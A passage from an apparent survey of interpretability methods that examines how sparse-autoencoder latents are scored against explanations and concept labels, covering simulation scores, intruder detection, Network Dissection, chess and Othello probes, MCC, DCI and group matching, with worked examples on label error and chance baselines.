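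These results don't show that language models exploit such cues. In the few fuzzing items where the middle token gave the wrong answer, the models rarely followed it. Chen also tested a commercial scorer on ordinary text cut at random points, where a token's position is uninformative. The mean correlation over 49 latents was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between latents, so the scorer was using the explanations. But the shortcuts make a score such as 0.84 hard to interpret, because a rule with no access to the explanation does better. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's result alongside every score. Chen also cites work in which SAEs trained on random networks scored well.

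### Human raters and scores without explanations

Studies with human raters can have the same problems. In a common kind of study, people see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether the explanation fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. Raters would accept "stop" as an explanation of the latent above, because every passage they saw would contain it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ratings to estimate how well an explanation describes a neuron's activations across all inputs. Because individual ratings are noisy, the paper combines them with a Bayesian method, which cut the number needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about five.

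A low score is ambiguous too, because the latent may have no clear meaning, the explainer may have described it badly, or the simulator may have misapplied a good description. For this reason, Paulo and Belrose (2025) drop the explanation in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They also reject the assumption that an interpretable latent's meaning must fit into a few words. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its pattern intuitively and tell activating examples from others.

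Their main test, intruder detection, shows the rater five short passages. Four activate the latent at a similar strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. The rater has to find the intruder, so random guessing is correct 20% of the time. The tokens on which the latent fires are highlighted in the four activating passages, and the same number of randomly chosen tokens are highlighted in the intruder.

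Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model. Their average accuracy was 65%, rising to 78% for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same task had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, although they were somewhat lower for most latents. This is good agreement, especially since each human score has a standard error of roughly 0.12 because the humans saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent. But the raters had designed the test and knew SAEs well, so the result may not hold for other people.

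Paulo and Belrose also tried a test that needs no powerful language model. A small network turns each passage into a vector, and a latent scores well if the passages that activate it are closer to one another than to other passages. This test is the text counterpart of the monosemanticity score. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with the human results, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the vectors reflect the whole passage rather than the specific tokens that activate the latent.

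Intruder detection does not solve the problem of broad explanations, because the intruder is also a more or less random passage. A rater could find it by noticing that the other four contain "stop", without learning that "don't" or "won't" has to come first. A high score therefore shows that the activating passages have something recognisable in common, which may be less specific than what the latent responds to.

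### Explanation scores for vision SAEs

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the simulation score to images and computed it for the 27 SAEs discussed in the previous section. Because images have no tokens, the researchers divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and used a captioning model to describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square. For each latent, they found the ten images that activated it most. They gave a Gemma language model the captions and activations for five of these images, and it generated an explanation. They then gave the same model the captions for the other five and for five random images, and it predicted the activation in all 160 squares. The score for a latent is the correlation between predicted and real activations, and the score for an SAE is the average over 200 of its more active latents.

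The table averages each SAE design over its nine combinations of network and dataset. Explained variance ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, and the mean explanation score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The SAE with the lowest explained variance had the second-highest explanation score, 0.42. The TopK design keeps a fixed number of the largest latents. The matching-pursuit design adds latents one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what remains of the activation vector at each step.

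| SAE design | Latents active | Explained variance | Monosemanticity score | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

The explanation score and the monosemanticity score did not correlate more strongly than 0.6 with each other or with any other measure. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the lowest monosemanticity scores but came first on the explanation score in six of the nine combinations. Some of this disagreement probably arises because the monosemanticity score penalizes latents that rarely fire.

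Monosemanticity scores and explanation scores also conflicted when the SAE latents were compared with the vision network's own neurons. In all four layers examined, the neurons had higher monosemanticity scores than the latents but lower explanation scores, so whether the SAE appears to have helped depends on the measure. The neurons' explanation scores are unreliable in the earlier layers, because most neurons there had no activity to predict in the test images and were not scored. Only about 19 of 200 neurons remained in the earliest layer, where neurons and latents had almost the same explanation scores.

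The explanation score of 0.08 for TopK latents may be due to the captions rather than to uninterpretable latents. The captions leave out much of what is in an image, and a square may cut an object in half. The choice of language model also affects the score. For one SAE, the mean score was 0.20 with the smallest Gemma model and 0.35 with a larger one. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a low score is due to the SAE. Shuffling the captions between squares reduced the score to about zero, so the scores do depend on what the captions describe.

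They also ran a user study on two latents, one for tree branches and one for water, to check the score against human judgement. Participants saw five images with a latent's activation in each square marked as low, medium or high, and wrote down what they thought the latent responded to. They then predicted the activations for ten more images. Sixteen of the 21 participants gave usable answers, and 14 of the 20 test images had enough activity to compute a correlation. Across those 14, the model's score and the average human score had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

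This is very little evidence that the score tracks interpretability. The interval is wide, and its calculation assumes the 14 images are independent, although they come from only two latents. More importantly, the correlation compares images, whereas researchers use the score to compare latents and SAEs. Two latents with obvious meanings can't show whether people would struggle with the latents that score near zero. Chiaburu and colleagues also excluded people whose explanations were missing or very vague, which removes the participants who found the latents hardest to interpret. At most, the study suggests that for an easily described latent, people and the model tend to find the same images hard to predict.

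### Good descriptions and missing concepts

On a test with suitable inputs, a high explanation score shows that a short description predicts when a unit fires. The score misses units that are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. EleutherAI found a latent that fired on unrelated function words and punctuation, so a description of its inputs would be a poor predictor of when it fires. But its direction made words such as "her" and "she" more likely to come next, and "promotes female pronouns" describes that effect well.

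The score also does not measure which concepts lack a unit. In the example of 100 images, the explanations "animal" and "dog" exactly predict when the two latents of dictionary 1 fire, and "animal that is not a dog" and "dog" exactly predict when those of dictionary 2 fire. Both dictionaries therefore get perfect detection and simulation scores, although dictionary 2 has no latent that fires on all 60 animals.

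A poor explainer might reveal the problem by accident. If it described the first latent of dictionary 2 as "animal", it would be wrong on the 40 dog images, which are half of the 80 images where that latent is silent, and the balanced accuracy would fall to 0.75. But this penalises the explanation, and a better explainer would restore the perfect score with the same dictionary. A dictionary made of a thousand copies of the "dog" latent would also have a perfect average. To find out whether a representation has a unit for "animal", researchers have to start from the concept and look for the unit, which requires images labelled for whether they show an animal.

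## Concept annotations and what they are true of

Researchers often call concept annotations "ground truth". The term covers labels from four kinds of source, and what a label is true of depends on its source.

| Source of the labels | Example | What a label is true of |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Bird attributes in photographs | The input, if the annotator judged correctly |
| A rule or a curated database | The position of the pieces after a series of chess moves | The input, under the rule's definition or as far as the database is complete |
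| A language or vision model | Headlines that mention a protest | The input, if the model judged correctly |
| The experimenter's own construction | Activation vectors built from known directions | The data or the activations, with certainty |

### Where the labels come from

The usual source of detailed human labels is CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes its vocabulary of 312 attributes, taken from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes form 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, recorded which attributes each photograph showed and how certain they were. Five workers marked the position of each body part, but only one worker, who was not a bird expert, provided each attribute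 label. Wah and colleagues warn that attributes are more open to error and subjective judgement than object classes. Caltech also warns that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, a common training set, so a network may already have been trained on some of them.

MS-COCO is a collection of images of everyday scenes. Its labels name objects from 80 categories, such as cars and umbrellas, but not their attributes. Klotz and colleagues use these object labels as concepts.

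*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) merged five existing datasets into one called Broden. It has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and most of the others apply to individual pixels. The merging removed positional distinctions such as "left" and "front", so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". A rule gives every pixel one of the 11 colour names, so not all of Broden's labels come from people.

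Labels computed by a rule can be free of error. For example, a program can use the moves of a chess game to work out exactly which piece is on each square. Labels from curated databases are less complete. If a protein database lists no function for part of a protein, that may be because nobody has studied that part.

Even an exact rule depends on a choice of definition. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model with sparse autoencoders* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that estimates the direction of neutrinos from pulses of light in the IceCube detector in Antarctica. The paper calls an event "clean" if pulses flagged for incomplete digitisation make up less than 5% of its pulses and carry less than 5% of its charge. Flagged pulses are more likely to be noise, but the flag is not a label for noise. A latent that matches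 "clean" therefore tracks the flag, and may or may not track noise. The network can process only 127 pulses, so for the 13% of events that have more, the researchers computed the label from the pulses that reached the network.

Labels from a language model can cover any concept that someone can describe. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers ask a model to mark which texts contain a concept. It also describes an evaluation by Wu and colleagues that used synthetic texts written to include or leave out each of 500 concepts, so the label records what a text was supposed to contain. Model-written labels are particularly risky when the network under test is also a language model. If both models learned from similar text, both may mistake sarcasm for praise, and their agreement would make the tested network's representation of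 praise look better than it is.

Features that an experimenter builds into activations avoid these problems. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates each activation vector as a weighted sum of known feature directions plus a fixed vector. Its standard set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and some features can occur only when a more general one does. The program records which features are active in each vector, so the labels are true of the vector itself. If the experimenter instead builds features into images or text and trains a network on them, the labels may not be true of the network's activations, because the network may ignore some features or merge them.

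### From the input to the network

Except for features built into activations, annotations are true of the input, whereas interpretability is a question about the network. A photograph of a bird with a striped belly has the same label whichever network processes it, even one with random weights. To get from "this unit agrees with the label" to "this unit represents the concept", a researcher needs three things to hold:

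- The unit fires on roughly the inputs that have the label.
- The inputs that have the label are the ones in which the concept is present.
- The unit fires because of the concept and not because of something that usually accompanies it.

F1 measures only how well the unit's firings agree with the labels. It can be high even when the labels are wrong or the unit responds to something other than the labeled concept.

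Klotz and colleagues warn that a latent may match an attribute because of the background or because two attributes tend to occur together. If most of the umbrellas in a dataset appear in street scenes, a latent for streets will agree fairly well with the label "umbrella". Pairs of images that differ only in whether an umbrella is present could reveal the mistake, but more photographs from the same dataset would not.

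A direction learned from labels can also be active on something that isn't an example of its concept. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, trained linear classifiers on the activations of a Llama model that processes images and text. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the direction for "person" was fairly active on the dog, although the photograph showed no person.

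Correct labels can also fail to match the network's activity. This model also has a separate activation vector for each patch of an image. If an annotator outlines a car, every patch inside the outline counts as "car", but the network may carry the information in only a few of them. Goldberg and colleagues tested this on OpenSurfaces, one of the datasets in Broden. Even in the best layer, only about 40% of the patches labelled with a concept were more active than the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. But most images that contained the concept had at least one patch above that level.

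The choice of patches therefore strongly affects the score. When Goldberg and colleagues used the most active patches to decide whether a COCO image contained a concept, the mean F1 was 0.83. It was 0.67 when they averaged over patches and 0.41 when they used a random patch. The network was the same in all three cases, so a low score may only mean that the researcher compared the label with the wrong activations.

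### Labels copied from the species

Many studies of CUB use a simplified version of its labels. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) were concerned about noise in the labels, partly because some workers would call a belly red where others would call it rufous, a reddish brown. So they took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then kept only the attributes that applied to at least 10 species, which left 112 of the 312.

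Majority voting removes some errors, but it also makes the labels describe the species instead of the individual photograph. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels agreed with the original ones on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Among the roughly 55% of pairs where the worker was most certain, agreement rose only to 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker had seen an attribute that the species-level label marked as absent. This happens when only a minority of the species, such as one sex, has the attribute. In the remaining cases, the attribute was typical of the species but the worker had not marked it, often because the photograph did not show it.

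A network can do well on the copied labels without detecting the attributes themselves. Concept bottleneck models first predict a list of attributes, then use them to predict the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained two models of this general kind on the copied labels, and both predicted about 95% of them correctly. A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have matched only about 82% of the copied ones. To reach 95%, a model has to recognise the species and predict its typical attributes.

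They then tested a model that scores each attribute from a small patch of the image, so the patch shows where the evidence for the score comes from. After training on the copied labels, the most active patch was near the right place for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. After training on the original labels, the figures were 59% and 46%. With the copied labels, the model often used the bird's head to predict the colour or pattern of its body.

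SAEs learn without labels, so copying the same labels to every photograph of a species can't distort the latents, but it can distort their scores. If one of those labels is "striped belly", a latent that detects the species by its head will match the label even in photographs where the belly is out of view. Klotz and colleagues avoid this by using the labels for individual images. However, each of those labels comes from a single worker, and Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph of a bird's head for which a worker had marked attributes of the body and tail.

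### How label errors limit F1

In the example of 100 images, Dictionary 1 has a latent that fires on exactly the 40 dog images, so its F1 for "dog" is 1 if the labels are correct. Suppose the annotators miss 8 of the dogs and label 4 foxes, from the 20 other animals, as dogs. The label "dog" is now on 36 images, and the latent fires on 32 of them. The label errors alone have lowered the latent's F1 to 2 × 32/(40 + 36) = 0.84.

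The loss is greater for rare concepts. Let p be the share of inputs that contain the concept, m the share of these that the annotators miss, and e the share of the other inputs that they label by mistake. The F1 of a perfect latent is then

F1 = 2p(1 − m) / (p + p(1 − m) + (1 − p)e)

In the dog example, p is 0.4, m is 0.2 and e is 4/60. If the same error rates applied to a concept present in only 10 of 100 images, the annotators would apply the label to 8 of those 10 and 6 of the other 90. The F1 of a perfect latent would fall to 16/24, or 0.67, even though the share of correct labels would rise from 88% to 92%. An average CUB attribute is about this rare, since Klotz and colleagues report that images have 32 of the 312 attributes on average. These error rates are invented, and the real ones for CUB are hard to estimate because no second worker labelled the same attributes.

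Random errors would lower the scores of all good latents but might leave their ranking intact. But people tend to make errors on similar inputs, which can change the ranking. A latent that fires on the 40 dogs and the 4 foxes agrees with the label on 36 images, which gives it an F1 of 72/80, or 0.90. It scores higher than the perfect latent because it also fires on the foxes that the annotators mislabeled as dogs.

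Klotz and colleagues call the annotations a scalable proxy for human judgement and acknowledge that annotation quality and granularity directly limit how well latents can match them. This limit also affects their experiments with edited images, because they use the matches to choose which latents to test.

### Vocabularies that are too coarse or too fine

Even accurate labels may mark different categories from the ones the network represents. If the 100 images had only the label "animal", the "dog" latent of dictionary 1 would agree with it on 40 of the 60 animals and have an F1 of 0.80, so a perfect dog detector would look like an imperfect animal detector. If the images had only the label "dog", both dictionaries would have a latent with an F1 of 1, and the test would not reveal that dictionary 2 has no "animal" latent.

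CUB has the opposite problem in places. Klotz and colleagues suggest that the attributes "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might share a latent for "yellow". A person would easily understand that latent, but it would match none of the three attributes exactly. They therefore match each attribute to a small group of latents, so that "yellow" can combine with others.

When the vocabulary lacks the right concept, a unit may get the nearest available label instead. One unit that Bau and colleagues examined got the label "crosswalk" from Broden, though a person had described it as detecting horizontal lines. They also asked raters whether labels fitted the images that activated a unit most strongly. For units that raters had found interpretable in the lowest layer of the image classifier AlexNet, the raters accepted 37% of the labels from Broden and 82% of the descriptions that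 people had written. For such units in the highest layer tested, they accepted 71% and 91%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of the units in the lowest layer well. A low score in that layer therefore partly reflects the limits of Broden's vocabulary.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Bau and colleagues accept that a unit will get a low score if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from Broden. This is a serious objection to testing a representation against a fixed list. A network may use concepts that nobody thought to label, and finding them would not raise a method's score. If the dictionary size is fixed, that method might score lower than one that found only listed concepts.

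Some evidence suggests that networks rely on unlisted concepts. When Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a bird's species from its original attribute labels alone, the best was correct 37.5% of the time. Models that work from the photographs often exceed 70%. Errors in the labels account for some of this difference, and photographs show degrees of colour and shape that yes-or-no labels leave out. But the models probably also use properties not among the 112 attributes.

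The neutrino network is a clearer case. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found latents for several physical concepts, including clean events and bright ones. Removing or overwriting these latents had almost no effect on the network's predicted direction. The prediction was most sensitive to a direction in the activations that had no simple physical name. A test against the physical concepts would have given the representation a good score but missed the part that mattered most for the network's task.

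Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. They accept that simpler methods have often done better at detecting a concept chosen in advance or making a model express it, but argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. An unknown concept in this sense may still be familiar to people. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

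One of their examples comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on how a language model adds 36 and 59. The active latents included one for a sum ending in 5 and one for adding a number near 40 to a number near 50. Few people would have listed the second concept before seeing it. In another example, a latent for "rabbit" was active after the model had written the first line of a rhyming couplet and before it began the second, which ended in that word. Intervention experiments supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme.

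The usual reply is that if a method cannot recover known concepts, we have little reason to trust the unknown ones it reports. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument about synthetic activations. SAEs assume that concepts are directions, so an SAE design that fails on data built to satisfy this assumption is unlikely to work on a real language model.

Peng and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and no longer need the latent. If they label headlines for surprise and find that surprising ones get more clicks, that result holds even if the latent missed half of the surprising headlines. But to test a claim about what the network represents, researchers still have to compare the latent with the new labels, so they face all the problems of annotation again. The argument supports adding concepts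 to the list after looking at the latents, but it does not remove the need for labels.

A dictionary may fail to recover a known concept because the network never represented it. For example, an image classifier may not need to distinguish a red belly from a rufous one, in which case a good dictionary should have no latent for the difference. The failure counts against the dictionary only if some other method can find the concept in the activations and the labels are accurate enough for a good latent to score well.

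Labelled concepts are also not a fair sample of the concepts a network might use. CUB's attributes come from a tool for identifying birds, and COCO labels common objects. A dictionary could represent plumage badly but textures or backgrounds well. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some of their unmatched latents may represent low-level or background concepts important to the network. Good scores on common objects are also limited evidence about latents for unfamiliar things.

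A matching score averaged over a list depends on how many of the listed concepts have a good latent, whereas a dictionary can be useful for discovery if only some of its latents are good. Suppose a dictionary of 4,096 latents has accurate latents for 30 of the 312 bird attributes and for 200 concepts that are not on the list. Its average score would be low, but a researcher who could identify those 200 latents and check each one would still learn a lot about the network.

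## Matching single units to annotated concepts

Concept annotations let researchers start from a concept and look for a unit that represents it. The most direct method is to take one unit at a time, determine which inputs activate it, and measure how closely those inputs match the ones labeled with the concept. Versions of this method differ in how they measure agreement, whether two concepts may share a unit, and whether several units may combine to match one concept.

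### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues applied this method to image networks in 2017. In a convolutional network, each unit produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing how active the unit is at each location in the image. Network Dissection compares these maps with the labelled pixels of Broden in four steps:

1. Record the unit's activation map on every image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in the dataset.
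3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels that exceed the threshold.
4. Divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either marked or labelled.

The result is the intersection over union, IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, where M is the set of marked pixels and L the set of labelled ones. The sums cover only images with labels in the same category as the concept, such as textures. IoU ranks units in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

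Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, and they label it with the concept that has the highest IoU. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have a detector, so ten "sky" detectors add only one to the score. The cut-off is lenient, since an IoU of 0.04 is an F1 of about 0.08. But the fixed activation threshold makes a high IoU impossible for common concepts. If 10% of all pixels show sky, a unit that marks 0.5% of pixels can't have an IoU above 0.05, even if every pixel it marks is sky. Changing the IoU cut-off changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

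Earlier researchers had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it. Yet the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. At least in this layer, then, the network's own units matched concepts better than random combinations did. The result also shows that a concept can be present despite a low matching score, because the rotated layer still held the same information in directions that no longer lined up with single units.

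Matching can also fall without a loss of accuracy in networks that nobody has rotated. Bau and colleagues trained the same AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but it had far fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its representation more freely as it learns.

### Known board positions

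Network Dissection depends on human labels, which can be wrong. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying small language models trained on board games. One model was trained on 20 million randomly generated Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. Both were given only lists of moves, without the board positions. The chess model still predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which suggests that it represents where the pieces are.

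The labels were properties of the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each of the 12 piece types on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways.

Coverage finds the best latent for each property and averages the results:

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(latent i above threshold t, property g)

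The sum is over the properties g in the set G, and the maximum is over all latents i and over thresholds t from 0 to 90% of a latent's highest activation. The best threshold was usually 20% or less.

Board reconstruction lets many latents contribute. On 1,000 games, the researchers listed every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for a property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that the property was present whenever any latent on its list fired, and computed the F1 of the whole predicted board. The table gives the best scores.

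| Score | SAE on a model with random weights | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents respond to combinations of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a latent has high precision for the knight but low recall, since the knight is often on f3 without the pawn on e4. The latent alone is therefore a poor match for the knight, but it can help reconstruct the board when combined with others. Linear probes can recover nearly every piece's position from the models' activations, so the SAEs' low coverage isn't due to missing information.

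That explanation doesn't hold for every property. On strategic concepts, the best latents had an F1 of only 0.38 for a fork (one piece attacking two others) and 0.33 for a pin (a piece that can't move without exposing the king). But linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67, so the model may not represent forks and pins linearly.

High scores can mislead too. The best latent for "the player to move has a queen" had an F1 of 0.96 in the trained model and 0.93 in the random one. Players tend to lose their queens as a game goes on, so a latent that tracks the move number would score well without any representation of the board. For "the player to move is in check", the scores were 1.00 and 0.13, which is much better evidence that the trained model represents the concept.

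For the same reason, Karvonen and colleagues did not score pieces on their starting squares. An SAE trained on the first layer, where probes find little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01. Including the starting squares raised it to 0.52, because most pieces are still on those squares early in a game. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this control but reports no equivalent in the language-model benchmarks it then discusses.

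### Matching by F1 or by correlation

Klotz and colleagues use a simpler version of coverage for vision SAEs. A latent counts as firing on an image if its activation is above zero. For each concept, they compute every latent's F1 score and keep the highest, then average these scores over concepts to get the dictionary's matching score. They call this one-to-one matching, although a latent can be the best match for several concepts.

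In the example of 100 images, both dictionaries have a latent that fires on exactly the 40 dogs, so both have an F1 of 1 for "dog". Dictionary 1 also has a latent with an F1 of 1 for "animal". In dictionary 2, the best latent for "animal" is the dog latent, whose F1 is only 0.8 because it misses the 20 other animals. The average over the two concepts is 1 for dictionary 1 and 0.9 for dictionary 2. This is the first measure in the example to show directly that dictionary 2 lacks an "animal" latent, although a reader would hardly guess from a score of 0.9 that a concept is missing.

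The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is an older measure that uses the strength of each activation. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) applies it to synthetic data to test whether a method has recovered each of the variables that generated the data. With optimal assignment, every concept must have a different unit, and the chosen pairing is the one with the highest total correlation:

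MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σ |ρ(f_π(j), zⱼ)|

Here zⱼ is the label for concept j, n is the number of concepts, π assigns a unit to each concept, and ρ is the ordinary correlation. A score of 1 means that each concept has its own unit, which matches the concept's label except for scale and sign.

In dictionary 2, the latent for dogs has a correlation of 1 with "dog" and 0.67 with "animal". The latent for other animals has a correlation of −0.41 with "dog" and 0.41 with "animal". The best assignment matches the first latent to "dog" and the second to "animal", for an MCC of 0.70. If concepts could share a unit, the first latent would be the best match for both and the score would be 0.83. Optimal assignment therefore lowers a dictionary's score when the best unit for one concept is already assigned to another.

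Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, left out the assignment and gave each concept its most correlated unit. They generated sentences from a grammar that controlled voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of SAE on two language models' activations for these sentences. They chose each unit using the training sentences and measured its correlation with the concept on 1,007 others. Linear probes generally did much better than the SAEs, except when two concepts almost always occurred together in the training data.

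### Disentanglement and completeness

A low MCC can occur because a unit responds to several concepts or because a concept involves several units. The disentanglement and completeness scores from the DCI set of measures distinguish these failures.

The researcher first trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the units, then calculates how much each unit contributes to each prediction. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i for concept j. For one unit, let pⱼ be its importance for concept j divided by its total importance for all concepts. For one concept, let qᵢ be the share of the total importance that belongs to unit i. Then

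Disentanglement of a unit = 1 + Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Completeness of a concept = 1 + Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts in the first formula and the number of units in the second, so both scores lie between 0 and 1. Disentanglement is 1 if the unit helps to predict only one concept, and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. Completeness is 1 if only one unit helps to predict the concept, and 0 if all units contribute equally. The I in DCI stands for informativeness, the classifier's accuracy, which shows whether the units contain information about the concept at all.

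Suppose the classifier is a decision tree, which splits the images on one latent at a time. In dictionary 1, it needs only the "animal" latent for "animal" and only the "dog" latent for "dog", so every score is 1. In dictionary 2, it needs both latents to predict "animal". The usual importance measure is based on how much each latent's split reduces the mixing of labels. By this measure, the latent for dogs has 44% of the importance and the one for other animals has 56%, so the completeness of "animal" is only 0.01. The latent for dogs has a disentanglement of 0.11 because it contributes to both concepts.

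Mueller and colleagues found that their SAEs scored high on disentanglement and informativeness but low on completeness. Most latents were informative about only one concept, but most concepts involved many latents. Despite the two high scores, the latents weren't good controls, because increasing the activation of the best latent for one concept often changed the model's output on unrelated concepts.

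These scores may also be unreliable for SAEs. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) tested MCC, disentanglement and a regression measure on representations with known factors. All three were reliable when the factors were independent and there were as many units as factors. With more units than factors, as is normal for an SAE, none was reliable for every kind of representation. The disentanglement score could be high even when the units mixed the factors together.

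### Building a group of latents

If an SAE divides a concept among several latents, one-to-one matching will give it a low score even though the latents jointly cover the concept. Klotz and colleagues give the example of "striped belly", which an SAE might divide into a latent for stripes and one for the belly region. This is another reason they match each concept to a small group of latents.

Trying every group would take too long, since a dictionary of 4,096 latents contains more than 11 billion groups of three. Their method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), adds one latent at a time. It keeps a residual, which is the set of labelled images that the group has not yet covered, and a prediction, which is the set of images on which at least one member fires. It works as follows:

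1. Set the residual equal to the label, and start with an empty prediction and an empty group.
2. Find the latent whose firings are most similar to the residual.
3. Remove the images on which this latent fires from the residual.
4. Add those images to the prediction, using a logical OR.
5. If the F1 between the prediction and the original label has not risen, stop without adding the latent to the group. Otherwise add it and return to step 2, unless the group has reached its maximum size.

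For "animal" in dictionary 2, the residual starts as all 60 animals. The latent for dogs is the most similar to it, with an F1 of 0.8, so it joins the group and the residual shrinks to the 20 other animals. The second latent fires on exactly those 20, so adding it raises the F1 to 1.

The similarity in step 2 need not be F1. Klotz and colleagues recommend F₀.₅, a case of the general formula

Fᵦ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

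Values of β below 1 favour precision, which helps because later latents can add missing images but can't remove false positives. Suppose a different dictionary has one latent that fires on all 100 images and two that each fire on a different half of the 60 animals. The first latent has the highest F1 for "animal", 0.75 compared with 0.67 for each of the others. If FBMP selected by F1, it would choose this latent, leaving an empty residual and a final score of 0.75. The first latent's F₀.₅ is 0.65 and the others' is 0.83, so with β = 0.5 FBMP would choose the other two in turn and reach an F1 of 1.

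Removing covered images from the residual stops FBMP from choosing near-duplicates. Simply taking the latents with the highest individual scores gives much worse results. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents on COCO, that approach had a score of 0.16 with groups of ten, compared with 0.40 for FBMP. (Both scores are corrected for chance, as explained below.)

Scores mostly levelled off beyond three latents, so Klotz and colleagues use three as the default maximum. When they allowed up to 20 on CUB, half the attributes needed no more than five latents, and very few needed more than ten. They consider groups that large hard to interpret and suspect the SAE has not properly learned those attributes.

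However, matching groups can hide feature absorption. In the running example, Dictionary 2 gets a perfect score for "animal" with a pair of latents, although it has no single latent for the concept, because the specific latent covers the cases the general one misses. A researcher can recover this information by reporting both the single-latent score and the group score. Here the rise from 0.8 to 1 shows that the dictionary covers the concept but divides it between latents.

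### Correcting for chance

A latent that fires on all 100 images has an F1 of 2 × 60/(100 + 60) = 0.75 for "animal", only slightly below the 0.8 of dictionary 2's best latent. The score is high because animals are common in the images. Correlation doesn't have this problem, because a latent with the same activation on every image gives no information about any label.

| Measure | Dictionary 1 | Dictionary 2 | Latent that always fires |
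|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for "dog", best latent | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |
| F1 for "animal", best latent | 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| F1 for "animal", best pair | 1 | 1 | – |
| MCC with optimal assignment | 1 | 0.70 | – |
| Completeness of "animal" | 1 | 0.01 | – |

Large dictionaries have a further advantage in both F1 and correlation, because having more latents to choose from improves the best match by chance alone. If each latent fired on 40 of the 100 images at random, its average F1 for "dog" would be 0.40, but the best of 128 such latents would have an F1 of about 0.56, and the best of 4,096 about 0.62. Chance would matter less with thousands of images, but it would still have some effect. Klotz and colleagues confirmed the advantage of larger dictionaries with untrained SAEs, whose matching scores rose steadily with dictionary size on both image collections.

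They address both problems by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, computed with the same matching method. This makes comparisons between sizes fairer, but the baseline is not pure chance, because each untrained latent is a random direction in the activations of a trained vision network and may pick up some real information about the image.

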